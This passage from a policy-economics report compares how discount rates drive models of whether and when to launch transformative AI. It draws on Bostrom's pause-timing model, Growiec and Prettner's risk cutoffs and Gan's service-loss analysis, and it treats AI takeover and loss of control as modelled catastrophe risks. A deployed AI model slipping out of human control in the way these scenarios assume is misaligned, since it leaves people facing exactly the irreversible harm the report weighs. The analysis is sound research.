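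Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that governments value avoiding extinction this way. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion on asteroid deflection and so cut the chance, over ten years, of a strike that kills the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of around $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use for lives lost a decade from now.

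Discounting alone could explain a tenfold gap over ten years only if the rate were about 23 percent a year, which is not a plausible measure of anyone's patience. Chevalier suggests other causes, namely that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, that each country may hope another will pay, and that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Only the last would be a reason to change Jones's calculation, since the other two explain why governments might spend too little.

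### A grid of discount rates

*The Economics of p(doom)* treats ρ more carefully. Growiec and Prettner compare a future in which AI takes over economic decisions, with growth of 5 to 40 percent a year, and one without a takeover, where growth stays at 1.75 percent. They run every case with ρ at 0.2, 1, 3 and 5 percent.

They use a grid because the discount rate combines several things. People may be impatient because they are short-sighted, fear death, or hold certain views on fairness between generations. A planner who cares about total wellbeing should subtract population growth from the rate, and one who worries about nuclear war or supervolcanoes should add the yearly chance that they cause extinction. Readers can then find the row that fits their own combination.

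The table shows two kinds of result for growth of 30 percent. The first is the highest chance the planner would tolerate that everyone dies as soon as AI takes over. If AI is instead certain to cause extinction eventually, the second is the fewest years between takeover and extinction that the planner would accept.

| ρ | Immediate risk, η = 1 | Extinction date, η = 1 | Immediate risk, η = 1.5 | Extinction date, η = 1.5 |
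|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 42 years | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 30 years | 0.28% | 118 years |

Growiec and Prettner regard a ρ of 3 percent and an η of 1.5 as realistic, so their main cutoff is 0.28 percent. One passage gives it as 0.0028 percent, but the paper's table and later discussion have 0.28 percent.

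Take the immediate risk under logarithmic utility first. The cutoff is

(g_AI − g_0) / (g_AI + ρ·v),

where g_AI and g_0 are growth with and without AI, and v is the value of a life-year today. In this paper v is about 10.8 years of consumption if η is 1. Immediate extinction takes away the lives people already have, starting now, while the benefits of growth take decades to build up. Discounting hits the benefits harder. Raising ρ from 1 to 5 percent therefore lowers the tolerated risk from 69 to 34 percent.

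Growiec and Prettner conclude that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results support this only when η is 1 or less. When η is 2, raising the rate of pure time preference from 0.2 to 5 percent makes the acceptable risk about six times as high, for the same reason that patience led to more caution in Jones's model.

If extinction is delayed, the benefits arrive before the loss, so a higher ρ makes building transformative AI more attractive whatever η is. If utility is already close to its ceiling, extinction after T years destroys a share e^(−ρT) of the value of the future. The planner accepts this loss once the share is no larger than the cutoff for immediate extinction. With η at 1.5 and ρ at 3 percent, the share falls to that cutoff, 0.28 percent, after 196 years.

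The choice of ρ matters more when the risk of extinction lies further in the future. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts out well-behaved but might cause extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003 percent chance that it does so at once. With η at 1.5, the highest tolerable chance of the later disaster is 0.08 percent if ρ is 0.2 percent, and 3.3 percent if ρ is 5 percent. This cutoff changes fortyfold, while the cutoff for immediate extinction changes less than fourfold.

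Their estimates of what society should pay show the same contrast. If η is 1 and growth is 30 percent, preventing certain extinction a century after takeover is worth 92 percent of consumption every year to the planner when ρ is 3 percent, but only 27 percent when ρ is 5 percent. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87 percent of consumption when ρ is 3 percent and 81 percent when ρ is 5 percent.

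They also model a danger that grows as consumption rises, approaching a maximum yearly chance of extinction. Under logarithmic utility, the highest maximum the planner would tolerate is about 1.1 percent a year when ρ is 1 percent, and 2 percent when ρ is 5 percent. A higher ρ gives less weight to both the later danger and the later riches, and in this case the reduced weight on the danger has the larger effect.

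When η is below 1, ρ can determine whether welfare with and without AI can be compared. Growiec and Prettner include an η of 0.7. Utility then grows at 0.3 times the rate of consumption growth, or 9 percent a year when consumption grows at 30 percent. None of their discount rates is that high, so welfare with AI is infinite. If ρ is 1 percent or more, welfare without AI is finite, and the planner should accept any risk below 100 percent. If ρ is 0.2 percent, welfare is infinite in both cases, and the calculation gives no answer. These results seem better treated as a reason not to use such a low η for explosive growth than as evidence for or against taking the risk.

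### Why the two sets of cutoffs differ so much

Growiec and Prettner's planner, with η at 2, ρ at 3 percent and growth at 30 percent, would refuse to build transformative AI if the risk of immediate extinction were above about 0.001 percent. Jones uses the same η and a similar discount rate, but his cutoff for 10 percent growth is 4.9 percent, thousands of times higher. Faster growth should have made Growiec and Prettner's cutoff higher than his.

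The difference comes from how much utility each model assigns to being alive. In Jones's model, a life-year is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the subsistence level of consumption, below which people die, and measure consumption as a multiple of that level. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. This number looks like average annual consumption in dollars, which would make the subsistence level one dollar a year.

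Under logarithmic utility this assumption is fairly harmless, because the logarithm of 47,000 is only 10.8. With η at 2, however, utility is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. People today already have 99.998 percent of the maximum utility, so growth can add at most 0.002 percent. A life-year is then worth 47,000 years of consumption, so an American who consumes $40,000 a year would value it at almost $1.9 billion, compared with Jones's figure of about $240,000.

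The table shows Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs for immediate extinction, recalculated with Jones's value of a life-year. It uses their original growth rates, 1.75 percent without AI and 30 percent with it.

| η | Life-year in Growiec and Prettner, in years of consumption | Their cutoff, ρ = 1% | Their cutoff, ρ = 5% | Cutoff if a life-year is worth 6, ρ = 1% | Cutoff if a life-year is worth 6, ρ = 5% |
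|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 69% | 34% | 78% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 12% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0007% | 0.0013% | 4.8% | 8.7% |

The two models agree closely when they use the same value of life. Raising ρ from 1 to 5 percent changes each cutoff by at most a factor of about two. Raising η from 1 to 2 divides each cutoff by 5 to 16 if a life-year is worth six years of consumption, and by tens of thousands under the original assumption. For a danger that arrives with the AI, η and the value of life therefore matter much more than ρ.

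Jones's value has better support because it comes from what people pay for safety, but it gives implausible results for the poor when η is 2. Setting the subsistence level at $1,000 a year would avoid most of that problem. If today's consumption is $47,000, a life-year would then be worth 46 years of consumption, and the cutoff with η at 2 and ρ at 3 percent would be 1.2 percent.

Growiec and Prettner say that with realistic risk aversion, a planner would avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe. They cite several heads of AI companies whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from about 10 to 25 percent, all above the paper's main cutoff of 0.28 percent. But if a life-year is worth six years of consumption, the paper's own η of 1.5 and ρ of 3 percent give a cutoff of 16 percent, which is higher than some of those estimates.

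## Discounting in models of how long to wait

The models in the previous section compare building transformative AI with never building it. People who call for a pause usually want a delay during which researchers make the AI safer. A delay gives up much less than never building AI, and the same discount rate can affect the two decisions in opposite ways.

### Counting life-years instead of money

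The philosopher Nick Bostrom models such a delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and leaves future generations for another paper. In his model, people now alive live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, new medicine cuts their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately.

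If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when the chance of survival times 1,400 years exceeds 40 years, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

Bostrom adds up years of life without converting them into dollars, so the growth term does not apply. Greater wealth can matter only by making each year better, which he handles with a separate weight. The discount rate therefore contains only pure time preference, ρ. It excludes the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, because his model already counts deaths.

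Bostrom uses low, medium and high rates of 1.5, 3 and 5 percent. He calls 3 percent standard but doesn't explain why. It is high for a rate of pure time preference. The economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 0.5 percent, and his low rate equals the one Nordhaus used in 2007. Three percent looks more like an official discount rate for money, and those rates usually allow for growth.

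Discounting at 3 percent greatly reduces the gain from a successful launch. A life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. Success therefore multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by 1.8 instead of 35, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent.

### How discounting changes the wait

In the next version of the model, safety research lowers the risk while people wait. Let p be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and let k be the rate at which research reduces it. (If risk falls by 10 percent a year, k is 10.5 percent in continuous time.) The yearly death rate is m₀ before a launch and m₁ after a successful one, and a success is worth V = 1/(m₁ + ρ) life-years. The best launch date follows from comparing the gains and losses from waiting slightly longer:

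1. Waiting gains kpV a year, because the launch becomes safer.
2. It also gains one life-year per year, the time people live through while they wait.
3. It loses (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p)V a year, because some people die before the launch and the rest get the prize later.
4. The gains equal the loss when p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k).

People should wait until the risk falls to this level and then launch. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the level is 18.6 percent without discounting and 15.1 percent with a ρ of 3 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall to the first level and 11.3 years to fall to the second.

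The table gives a selection of Bostrom's results when AI makes life longer but no better.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
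| 50% | 1% | launch now | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 50 years | 76 years | 103 years |
| 50% | none | launch now | launch now | never | never |

A higher discount rate never shortens the wait in this table, even though impatient people usually want things sooner. Waiting postpones a gamble, and people go on living in the meantime. If the gamble fails, they lose the next few decades, while success mostly adds years that are much further away. Discounting shrinks the value of those distant years far more than that of the near ones, so a higher rate makes the gamble less attractive.

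Bostrom concludes that discounting alone rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. That is true in the rows where risk falls by at least 10 percent a year. When risk falls by only 1 percent a year, a ρ of 3 percent turns an immediate launch into a 29-year wait, and even the low rate adds 35 years to the wait if the initial risk is 80 percent. Some of his longest waits, such as 612 years when an initial risk of 80 percent falls by 0.1 percent a year, are nearly the same as never launching, because almost everyone whose interests the model counts would be dead by then.

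The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, or about 200 million deaths in the first year. By his figure, 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. If the death rate stayed at 0.76 percent, the undiscounted wait of 9.4 years would become about 20. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right wait for these inputs is probably between the two.

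### When life afterwards is also better

If superintelligence makes each year of life better, waiting delays a benefit that people would otherwise start to enjoy at once, so impatience becomes a reason to hurry. The next table shows the wait when the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Bostrom's tables cover most of these cases, and his formula gives the rest.

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
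|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

Raising the discount rate ρ shortens the wait if life after the launch is more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k times as good as life before it, and lengthens the wait below that threshold. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the threshold is 1.23. With progress of 1 percent a year it is 3.4, so raising ρ lengthens the wait even if life becomes twice as good. In that case, if the risk starts at 80 percent, raising ρ from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 22 to 31 years.

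Bostrom says people with higher discount rates should prefer an earlier launch, as should the old, the sick and the poor. His formula supports this only if they expect their lives to improve enough.

He then allows that people may value a tenth extra century less than the first. This second kind of diminishing utility applies to a person's total discounted life-years rather than to consumption. His curvature of 0.26, taken from studies of how patients value survival, raises the 6.7-year wait in the table to 8.4 years.

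The most elaborate version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In one scenario the risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 percent for five years and at 2 percent after that. With ρ at 3 percent, life twice as good after launch and an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, roughly the length of the two fastest phases. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then take time before launching it.

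Much of the reason to hurry is that people die during the pause. If other medical advances had already cut the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause in that scenario would be 6.3 years at a ρ of 3 percent and 14.9 years at 1.5 percent. When few people die while waiting, most of the reason to keep the pause short is impatience for a better life, so the choice of ρ matters a good deal.

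### Objections to the model

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, many readers objected that it counted only people now alive. The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a total of life-years leaves out both wishes. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may still deserve some weight in a more complex one. He added that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not written.

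Another reader argued that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer before any modelling begins. If only the living count, and only AI can save them from death, the conclusion that they should gamble on AI is unsurprising. The reader added that governments do plan for people not yet born, for example when they store nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and may even leave those generations worse off by running up debt. His reply may describe what governments do, but it gives little reason to think they are right to do it.

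One reader tested how much the result depends on ignoring later generations entirely. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, and no discounting, the best wait for people now alive is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for everyone born later, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. By then the risk would be about 6 percent instead of nearly 19. If they would give up half, they could wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considers. I find this the most damaging objection because it keeps all his other assumptions and adds only a small amount of concern for anyone else.

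Other readers thought that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and that a billion years would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but said that his fuller models, which include discounting, would not give that result. The basic timing model doesn't give it either. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, making life expectancy after launch infinite shortens the undiscounted wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. Life expectancy after launch is already so long that extending it hardly affects the balance between the risk of dying before the launch and the risk of dying because of it. The figure matters much more when the choice is between launching now and never launching.

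Several people also asked why the paper gives so little space to other ways of living longer, such as ordinary medical research or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom accepted that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer, but he doubted that many people would choose to be frozen and noted that research on ageing has been slow. Another objection was that a badly controlled AI might leave people in a condition worse than death. The model omits this outcome, and including it would favour waiting at any discount rate.

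### A pause in Jones's growth model

Houlden's blog post *'The AI Dilemma'*, which the previous section used to explain when to switch off a dangerous AI, also adds a pause to Jones's model. While the AI runs, the economy grows by 30 percent a year and humanity faces a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that chance to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The economy grows by 2 percent a year during the pause and after the AI is switched off.

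Houlden takes discount rates of 2 to 4 percent from American and British government practice, and suggests less than 1 percent for people who give great weight to the far future. But he uses these rates to discount wellbeing, whereas governments discount money. The British rate he cites, 3.5 percent, included two percentage points for growth. His utility function already accounts for growth, so discounting wellbeing at that rate counts it twice.

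In his results, the six-month pause raises welfare only if η is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in danger. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and typical losses are around 0.4 percent. He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, assuming that each year cuts the danger by about 10 percent. The best pauses he finds include one of 5 years, which lowers the yearly danger to 0.6 percent, and one of 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27 percent. Lower discount rates make the best pause much longer.

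The results for higher values of η are less reliable. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error had caused his code to miss some of the best pauses, and that a corrected version finds worthwhile pauses in more cases. The six-month results may have a similar problem. With η at 2, ρ at 2 percent and a life-year worth six years of consumption, the assumptions he describes imply that even the smaller cut in danger raises welfare by about 0.07 percent.

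Patience favours a pause in Houlden's model, whereas in Bostrom's first table it favoured an earlier launch. Houlden assumes the danger continues for as long as the AI runs, which can be decades, so most of the benefit of a safer AI comes in later years, while the pause reduces people's income almost immediately. In Bostrom's model the danger comes all at once on the launch date, and the extra years of life come later.

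### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but it may have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes, so the best plan is to start with a few sectors and speed up later.

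Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption, for two reasons. First, they assume that the damage is proportional to what the technology can do, so the damage grows faster too. Second, when growth is faster, less is lost during a short delay relative to everything that comes after it.

The second reason depends on how they discount. Their household is risk-neutral, so η is zero and the Ramsey rule has no growth term. The net discount rate on output that grows at g is then ρ − g. Suppose ρ is 5 percent. If output from the new technology grows by 2 percent a year, the first year accounts for about 3 percent of its total present value. If it grows by 4 percent, the first year accounts for about 1 percent. Damage that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of $33 in the first case and $100 in the second.

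As g approaches ρ, the best level of adoption falls to zero. Both the benefits and the possible damage become almost infinite, and a delay hardly reduces the benefits. A higher ρ speeds up adoption, because the gains start at once while irreversible damage would continue far into the future.

The result is hard to apply to explosive growth. The model requires ρ to be greater than g, because otherwise total welfare would be infinite. With growth of 30 percent a year, people would have to care at least a quarter less about their wellbeing next year than about their wellbeing now.

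The assumption that the household is risk-neutral matters even more. With η at 1 or more, the net discount rate on small proportional gains and losses, ρ + (η − 1)g, does not fall as growth rises, so the share of total value lost to a short delay does not shrink. With η above 1, richer people would also care less about damage that grew with output, unless it was severe enough to make them poor. Faster growth is therefore a reason for slower adoption mainly when an extra dollar stays valuable no matter how rich people become.

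Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that, whether or not anyone uses the technology, it keeps improving and society keeps learning about the danger. Their argument supports pausing deployment better than pausing development, which would also stop the improvement.

### The cost of a one-year pause

None of these papers works through the simplest case, in which a one-year pause removes all the risk of a launch. The arithmetic below is original to this report.

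In this model, a planner can launch AI now, with a chance p of killing everyone immediately, or pause for a year and then launch with no such risk. Consumption grows 30 percent a year with AI and 2 percent without it. A life-year is worth six years of today's consumption, AI does not change how long people live, and the population is constant. The break-even risk reduction is the value of p at which the planner is indifferent between pausing and launching now.

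With η at 1, yearly wellbeing is 6 + ln c, where today's consumption is 1. At a ρ of 1 percent:

1. Launching now and surviving is worth 6/ρ + 0.30/ρ² = 600 + 3,000 = 3,600.
2. During the pause, consumption grows by 2 percent instead of 30. At every later date ln c is 0.28 lower than it would have been, which makes people 24 percent poorer.
3. The present value of that shortfall is 0.28 × (1 − e^(−ρ))/ρ² = 27.9.
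4. The break-even risk reduction is 27.9/3,600, or 0.77 percent.

With η at 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. The steps are similar:

1. Launching now and surviving is worth 7/0.01 − 1/0.31 = 696.8.
2. The pause costs 0.89, because people take slightly longer to approach the upper limit of 7.
3. The break-even risk reduction is 0.89/696.8, or 0.13 percent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ. For comparison, it also gives the risk cutoff, where the alternative is never to build the AI.

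| ρ | Risk cutoff, η = 1 | Break-even for a one-year pause, η = 1 | Risk cutoff, η = 2 | Break-even for a one-year pause, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.013% |
| 1% | 78% | 0.77% | 4.3% | 0.13% |
| 3% | 58% | 1.7% | 7.4% | 0.36% |
| 5% | 47% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 0.56% |

A planner who would accept a 78 percent risk of extinction rather than live without AI forever should still wait a year if doing so removes a 1 percent risk. Even at a ρ of 5 percent, the year's wait is worthwhile if it removes 2.3 percentage points of risk.

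Few pauses would remove all the risk. If a year of research cut the risk by a tenth and η were 1, waiting that year would be worthwhile when the initial risk was above about 7 percent with ρ at 1 percent, or 14 percent with ρ at 3 percent. With η at 2, those thresholds would be about 1.2 and 2.8 percent.

A higher ρ makes the pause harder to justify whether η is 1 or 2, because the loss from extinction lies further in the future than the loss from the pause. With η at 2, nearly all the loss from the pause falls in the first ten years, while extinction would also take away every later year. With η at 1, the pause leaves people poorer forever, but the loss from extinction keeps growing as people get richer.

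### Early and late gains and losses

That result depends on timing, which the next table varies while keeping a one-year pause that removes all the risk. The first four rows use η = 1 and the growth rates above. The last two use Bostrom's death rates and ignore growth.

| What launching now would bring | Break-even, ρ = 1% | Break-even, ρ = 3% | Break-even, ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth at once, danger at once | 0.77% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
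| Fast growth at once, danger after 50 years | 0.90% | 4.0% | 12% |
| Fast growth after 20 years, danger at once | 0.74% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Fast growth after 50 years, danger at once | 0.68% | 0.70% | 0.33% |
| Longer lives, danger at once | 2.39% | 2.36% | 2.34% |
| Longer lives twice as good, danger at once | 2.9% | 3.9% | 4.8% |

If the danger comes late, a higher ρ strongly favours going ahead. Raising ρ from 1 to 5 percent makes a catastrophe in 50 years count for much less, while most of what a pause gives up would still come soon. The planner then needs a 12-point cut in risk to justify a one-year delay. The choice of ρ should therefore matter far more if the worry is that AI will slowly escape human control over several decades than if it is about the day of the launch.

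Late growth has the opposite effect. If AI takes 50 years to speed up the economy, a pause delays gains that an impatient planner hardly values, while an immediate catastrophe would still destroy what people have now. Raising ρ from 3 to 5 percent then halves the reduction in risk needed to justify the pause. With a lag of 20 years, the required reduction rises at first as ρ increases, then starts to fall.

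If the only benefit of a launch is longer lives, ρ hardly affects whether a pause this short is justified. The break-even point stays close to 2.4 percent, roughly the share of people who would die during the year under Bostrom's assumption. With the actual share of 0.76 percent, it would be about 0.7 percent. Discounting has strong effects in Bostrom's first table only when safety improves slowly, because people then have to decide whether to wait decades for a modest cut in risk. If life after a launch is also twice as good, part of the benefit starts at once, and a higher ρ again makes the pause harder to justify.

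### Delay or never

The effect of raising ρ depends as much on the alternative to building AI now as on the timing. With η at 1, raising ρ from 1 to 5 percent lowers the risk cutoff from 78 to 47 percent, so the planner becomes more cautious about building AI at all. But the planner also becomes less willing to wait, because the same change triples the break-even point for a one-year pause.

Refusing AI forever gives up its whole benefit, while delaying it by a year gives up a fraction of about ρ + (η − 1) × 2 percent, where 2 percent is the growth rate without AI. When η is 1, the fraction is ρ. A higher ρ shrinks the benefit, because much of it lies in the future, but raises the share lost by waiting a year.

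Bostrom's model behaves the same way when life after launch is twice as good. Introducing a ρ of 3 percent lowers the highest acceptable risk from 99 to 72 percent if the alternative is never to launch, but it shortens the wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

Bostrom fears that a moratorium meant to be brief could become permanent, perhaps because the people in charge keep finding reasons to put off the launch. This could happen because people often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, and may then prefer "not today" each time the date arrives. Discounting at a constant rate does not cause this problem, since the level of risk at which people should launch stays the same from year to year.

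With η at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, a 1 percent chance that the pause never ends reduces expected welfare about as much as the planned year of delay does, and raises the break-even risk reduction from 0.77 to about 1.5 percent. With ρ at 3 percent, the chance of a permanent pause would have to be 3 percent to double the loss.

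## Discounting in estimates of the output a pause would forgo

The break-even figures in the previous section measure the wellbeing that a pause would forgo. Many objections to a pause concern something more concrete, such as lost sales, lost services or slower growth, but few people have tried to quantify these losses. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, raised the question on a forum after seeing no great analysis of it. Existing estimates apply discount rates from zero to 35 percent a year to quite different things.

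### Lost AI revenue

In May 2026 an investor published a model of how a pause would affect share prices. In the model's scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, which cuts the pace of progress to a fifth. Regulation then holds improvement to half the unrestricted rate. AI revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion instead of $201 trillion, and the investor estimates the net present value of the revenue lost from 2028 to 2040 at $112 trillion.

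The investor's post gives neither the discount rate nor a reason for it, but the yearly losses imply a rate of about 18 percent if discounting starts from 2028, or 16 percent if it starts from 2027. The investor expects interest rates in 2029 to be 11 percent without a pause and 7 percent with one. The implied discount rate is higher than both, which could reflect a risk premium or further rises in interest rates.

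The table shows the same losses discounted at other rates. The last two rows use the Ramsey rule with ρ at 1 percent and growth rising in equal yearly steps from 3 percent in 2028 to 30 percent in 2040, close to the investor's forecast.

| Discount rate | Value in 2028 of the lost revenue |
|---|---|
| 3% | $404 trillion |
| 11% | $195 trillion |
| 18% (implied by the published figure) | $112 trillion |
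| 30% | $47 trillion |
| Ramsey rule, η = 1 | $115 trillion |
| Ramsey rule, η = 2 | $38 trillion |

The published figure fits the investor's growth forecast well if η is 1, though perhaps by coincidence. Keeping the revenue forecast but discounting at 3 percent would make the figure 3.6 times as large.

The total also depends on the end date. In 2040 the yearly loss is still growing by 42 percent, much faster than the 18 percent discount rate, so one more year would add more to the total than 2040 did. About a third of the $112 trillion comes from slow progress after the pause. If revenue instead stood still for two years and then followed its original path, the loss would be about $75 trillion.

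### Lost services to customers

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) counts forgone services instead of forgone revenue. A leading AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Under one policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models along the original path, a year late. Because computing power quadruples every year, the delayed development takes an eighth of the total instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing for 30 months.

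Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, and all of the first two years' value. The chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For the 8 percent figure, Gan assumes that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the central case, where the risk would be 2 percent.

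Gan discounts service value at 3 percent a year and gives no reason for the rate in the main text. The rate applies to the square root of the services customers receive, after an adjustment for quality. The square root makes each extra unit of service worth less than the one before, as a utility function with η at 0.5 would. The formula therefore already accounts for the falling value of extra services as they grow, and the 3 percent works like pure time preference.

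The choice of rate has a modest effect on the result. The five-year loss would be 12 percent with no discounting and 22 percent at a rate of 30 percent. The higher rate makes the policy look worse because customers lose the earliest services, which discounting shrinks least. The horizon matters far more. Once development is complete, full-speed service value doubles every year, so the ten-year loss would be only about 0.4 percent.

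Gan treats the loss of services as an opportunity cost and does not convert risk into service value. Converting it would require a price for losing control of AI, which depends on the value of life, on ρ and on how much future generations count. Gan keeps the two results separate, so a regulator can first set a limit on monthly risk and then look for the policy that meets it with the smallest loss of services.

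That still leaves a choice between policies that meet the limit. In Gan's central case, the one with the smallest loss of services devotes 7.5 months to safety research, forgoes 4.1 percent of five-year service value and leaves a risk of 8 percent. The policy with a full year of safety research forgoes 13 percent and leaves a risk of 2 percent. Deciding whether the six-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth the additional lost services requires placing some value on reducing risk.

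The separation also makes full speed look better than it is. The 13 percent loss is relative to the services people would get if full-speed development went well, which has a one-in-four chance on Gan's figures. If a catastrophe ended all services, expected service value over five years would be about three times as high under the safety policy as at full speed.

### Delaying an open-weight release

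*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies a narrower kind of delay. A developer has a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and must decide whether and when to let anyone download its parameters (an open-weight release). With Commey's main inputs, the best plan is to give selected defenders the model first and release it publicly, with safeguards, 1.72 years later. This plan scores −1.067 in arbitrary units of welfare, slightly better than −1.112 for releasing the model with safeguards at once.

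Commey discounts welfare at 35 percent a year. Because the rate applies directly to welfare, it is a rate of pure time preference, and it is more than 20 times the 1.5 percent Nordhaus used. At 35 percent, harm ten years away counts for 3 percent of the same harm today. Commey lists the rate among his illustrative assumptions and never varies it. He gives no reason for it, though a high rate might make sense if AI models go out of date quickly.

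The model discounts benefits and harms at 35 percent a year but does not discount the penalty for delay, which is fixed at 0.10 for each year of waiting. After 1.72 years, a unit of benefit counts for 55 percent of its original value, while another month of delay subtracts as much as the first month did. This biases the model against long waits.

Applying the discount rate to the delay cost as well changes the total charge for a wait of τ years from 0.10·τ to

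0.10 · (1 − e^(−ρτ)) / ρ.

The charge for a 1.72-year wait falls from 0.172 to 0.129. The best wait then rises to two years, the longest the model allows, and its advantage over immediate release grows from 0.045 to about 0.10.

The discount rate has an even larger effect. Lowering ρ from 35 to 3 percent, with Commey's other inputs unchanged, makes immediate release with safeguards the best option. Waiting postpones a one-time loss of 0.38 from an irreversible release, and a one-year delay of that loss is worth 0.11 at 35 percent but only 0.01 at 3 percent. Much of the model's case for delay therefore depends on the 35 percent rate, which Commey neither defends nor tests.

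### A small change in growth

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), the economist Matt Clancy estimated what slightly faster technological progress would be worth to Americans. He does not discuss AI or a pause, but the same calculation in reverse gives the cost of slowing progress. In his scenario, growth rises from 2 to 2.1 percent for one year and then returns to normal, which leaves each person about $90 a year better off. Over 25 years and 340 million people, that adds up to $765 billion. Health gains bring the total to about $1.2 trillion.

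Clancy leaves out discounting to keep this first calculation simple. At 3 percent a year, the $765 billion would fall to $538 billion. But he also holds the gain at $90, although 0.1 percent of a growing income rises every year. Allowing for 2 percent growth and 3 percent discounting gives $677 billion, not far from his original figure. With η at 1, the growth in a proportional gain cancels the growth term in the discount rate, so leaving out both is a reasonable shortcut, and would be even if growth were 30 percent.

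Clancy then built a fuller model that does discount, and it also gives $1.2 trillion. He explains in *What is progress worth?* that the model calculates the yearly cash payments that would make people as well off as the faster progress would, and then how much money a fund would need today to make those payments, given a market interest rate. Neither of his descriptions gives the default rate or a reason for choosing it. The projections run for 300 years, according to *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), which presents the calculator for Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker where Clancy works.

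Users of the calculator can change the growth and interest rates separately. This matters little near 2 percent growth, and Clancy told 80,000 Hours why he is sceptical that advanced AI would make growth explode. But entering 30 percent growth while leaving the interest rate at a few percent is inconsistent with the Ramsey rule, unless an extra dollar is worth almost as much to very rich future people as to people today. The payments needed would also grow faster than the fund could earn interest, so the result would depend mainly on the calculation stopping after 300 years.

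### Fast growth with an ordinary discount rate

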